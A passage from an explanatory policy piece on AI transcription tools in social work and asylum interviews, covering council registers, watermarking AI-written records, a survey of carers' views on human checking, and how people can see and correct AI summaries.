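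The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to make councils register their transcription tools as well, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with legal rights in social care, the institute also wants people to be able to identify AI-generated care records, for example through a "watermark". Both measures are useful, because a lawyer could learn from the register that a council uses such a tool, but would need the mark on the record to know whether the tool wrote a particular note.

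### Notice and the chance to correct

People care whether someone checks an AI note about them. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, which Jed Meers, one of the researchers, described in the CELCIS webinar. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of a care needs assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool summarised the conversation, and only one of these mentioned that the social worker checked the summary.

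Carers rated the assessment much lower on almost every measure when the scenario mentioned no check. When it mentioned one, they rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as a person. In their written comments, most were cautiously willing to accept such tools if someone checked the output and people had a proper chance to consent. A smaller, disproportionately older group opposed any use of AI in social care.

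The carers were responding to a statement that a check took place, and could not tell how good the check was. A council could therefore win people's approval by promising a check, even if it took only two minutes. A notice should describe what staff actually do, such as "your social worker compares the main points with the recording", and the council should update it if the practice changes.

Telling people that AI was used is only a first step, because they can't correct a summary they haven't seen. They may also need the record years later. Professional Social Work Magazine quotes the institute as saying that care records can help people understand significant events in their lives and seek redress. A false statement in a child's file could mislead her when she reads it as an adult.

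Public bodies also have reasons to be cautious. Sending out every summary takes time, and an asylum applicant may need an interpreter to read hers. Some people will dispute the wording of unimportant points, and others may add new claims that the official then has to assess. In social work, talking about the tool can do harm. Some social workers in the study avoided recording people with paranoia or schizophrenia, and others worried about children who had bad memories of recorded police interviews.

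That last problem is a reason to take notes by hand, since recording such a person without telling them would be worse. The burden of disclosure is a weaker objection, because the public body can leave out summaries that officials use only to find passages in the transcript. But the person should see a summary before the decision if an official may quote it or reason from it, or if it will stay on file as an account of what the person said.

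On a home visit, a social worker can check the summary by reading its main points aloud to the mother before leaving. She would immediately object if it wrongly said she had talked about suicide. But some people will agree with anything an official reads to them, especially if they are frightened of losing a child, so she should also receive a copy and have a week or two to respond. For an asylum claim, the Home Office could send the summary and transcript together to the applicant's lawyer. If the applicant has no lawyer, an interpreter could read the summary to them.

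A correction should appear beside the original wording, with the date and the evidence for it. If the official and the applicant disagree about what was said, a third person can listen to the recording. New claims belong in a separate statement, so nobody later mistakes them for part of the interview. The office should send the correction to everyone who received the earlier version. Otherwise, the health service in the social work example would keep quoting the false claim after the council had removed it.
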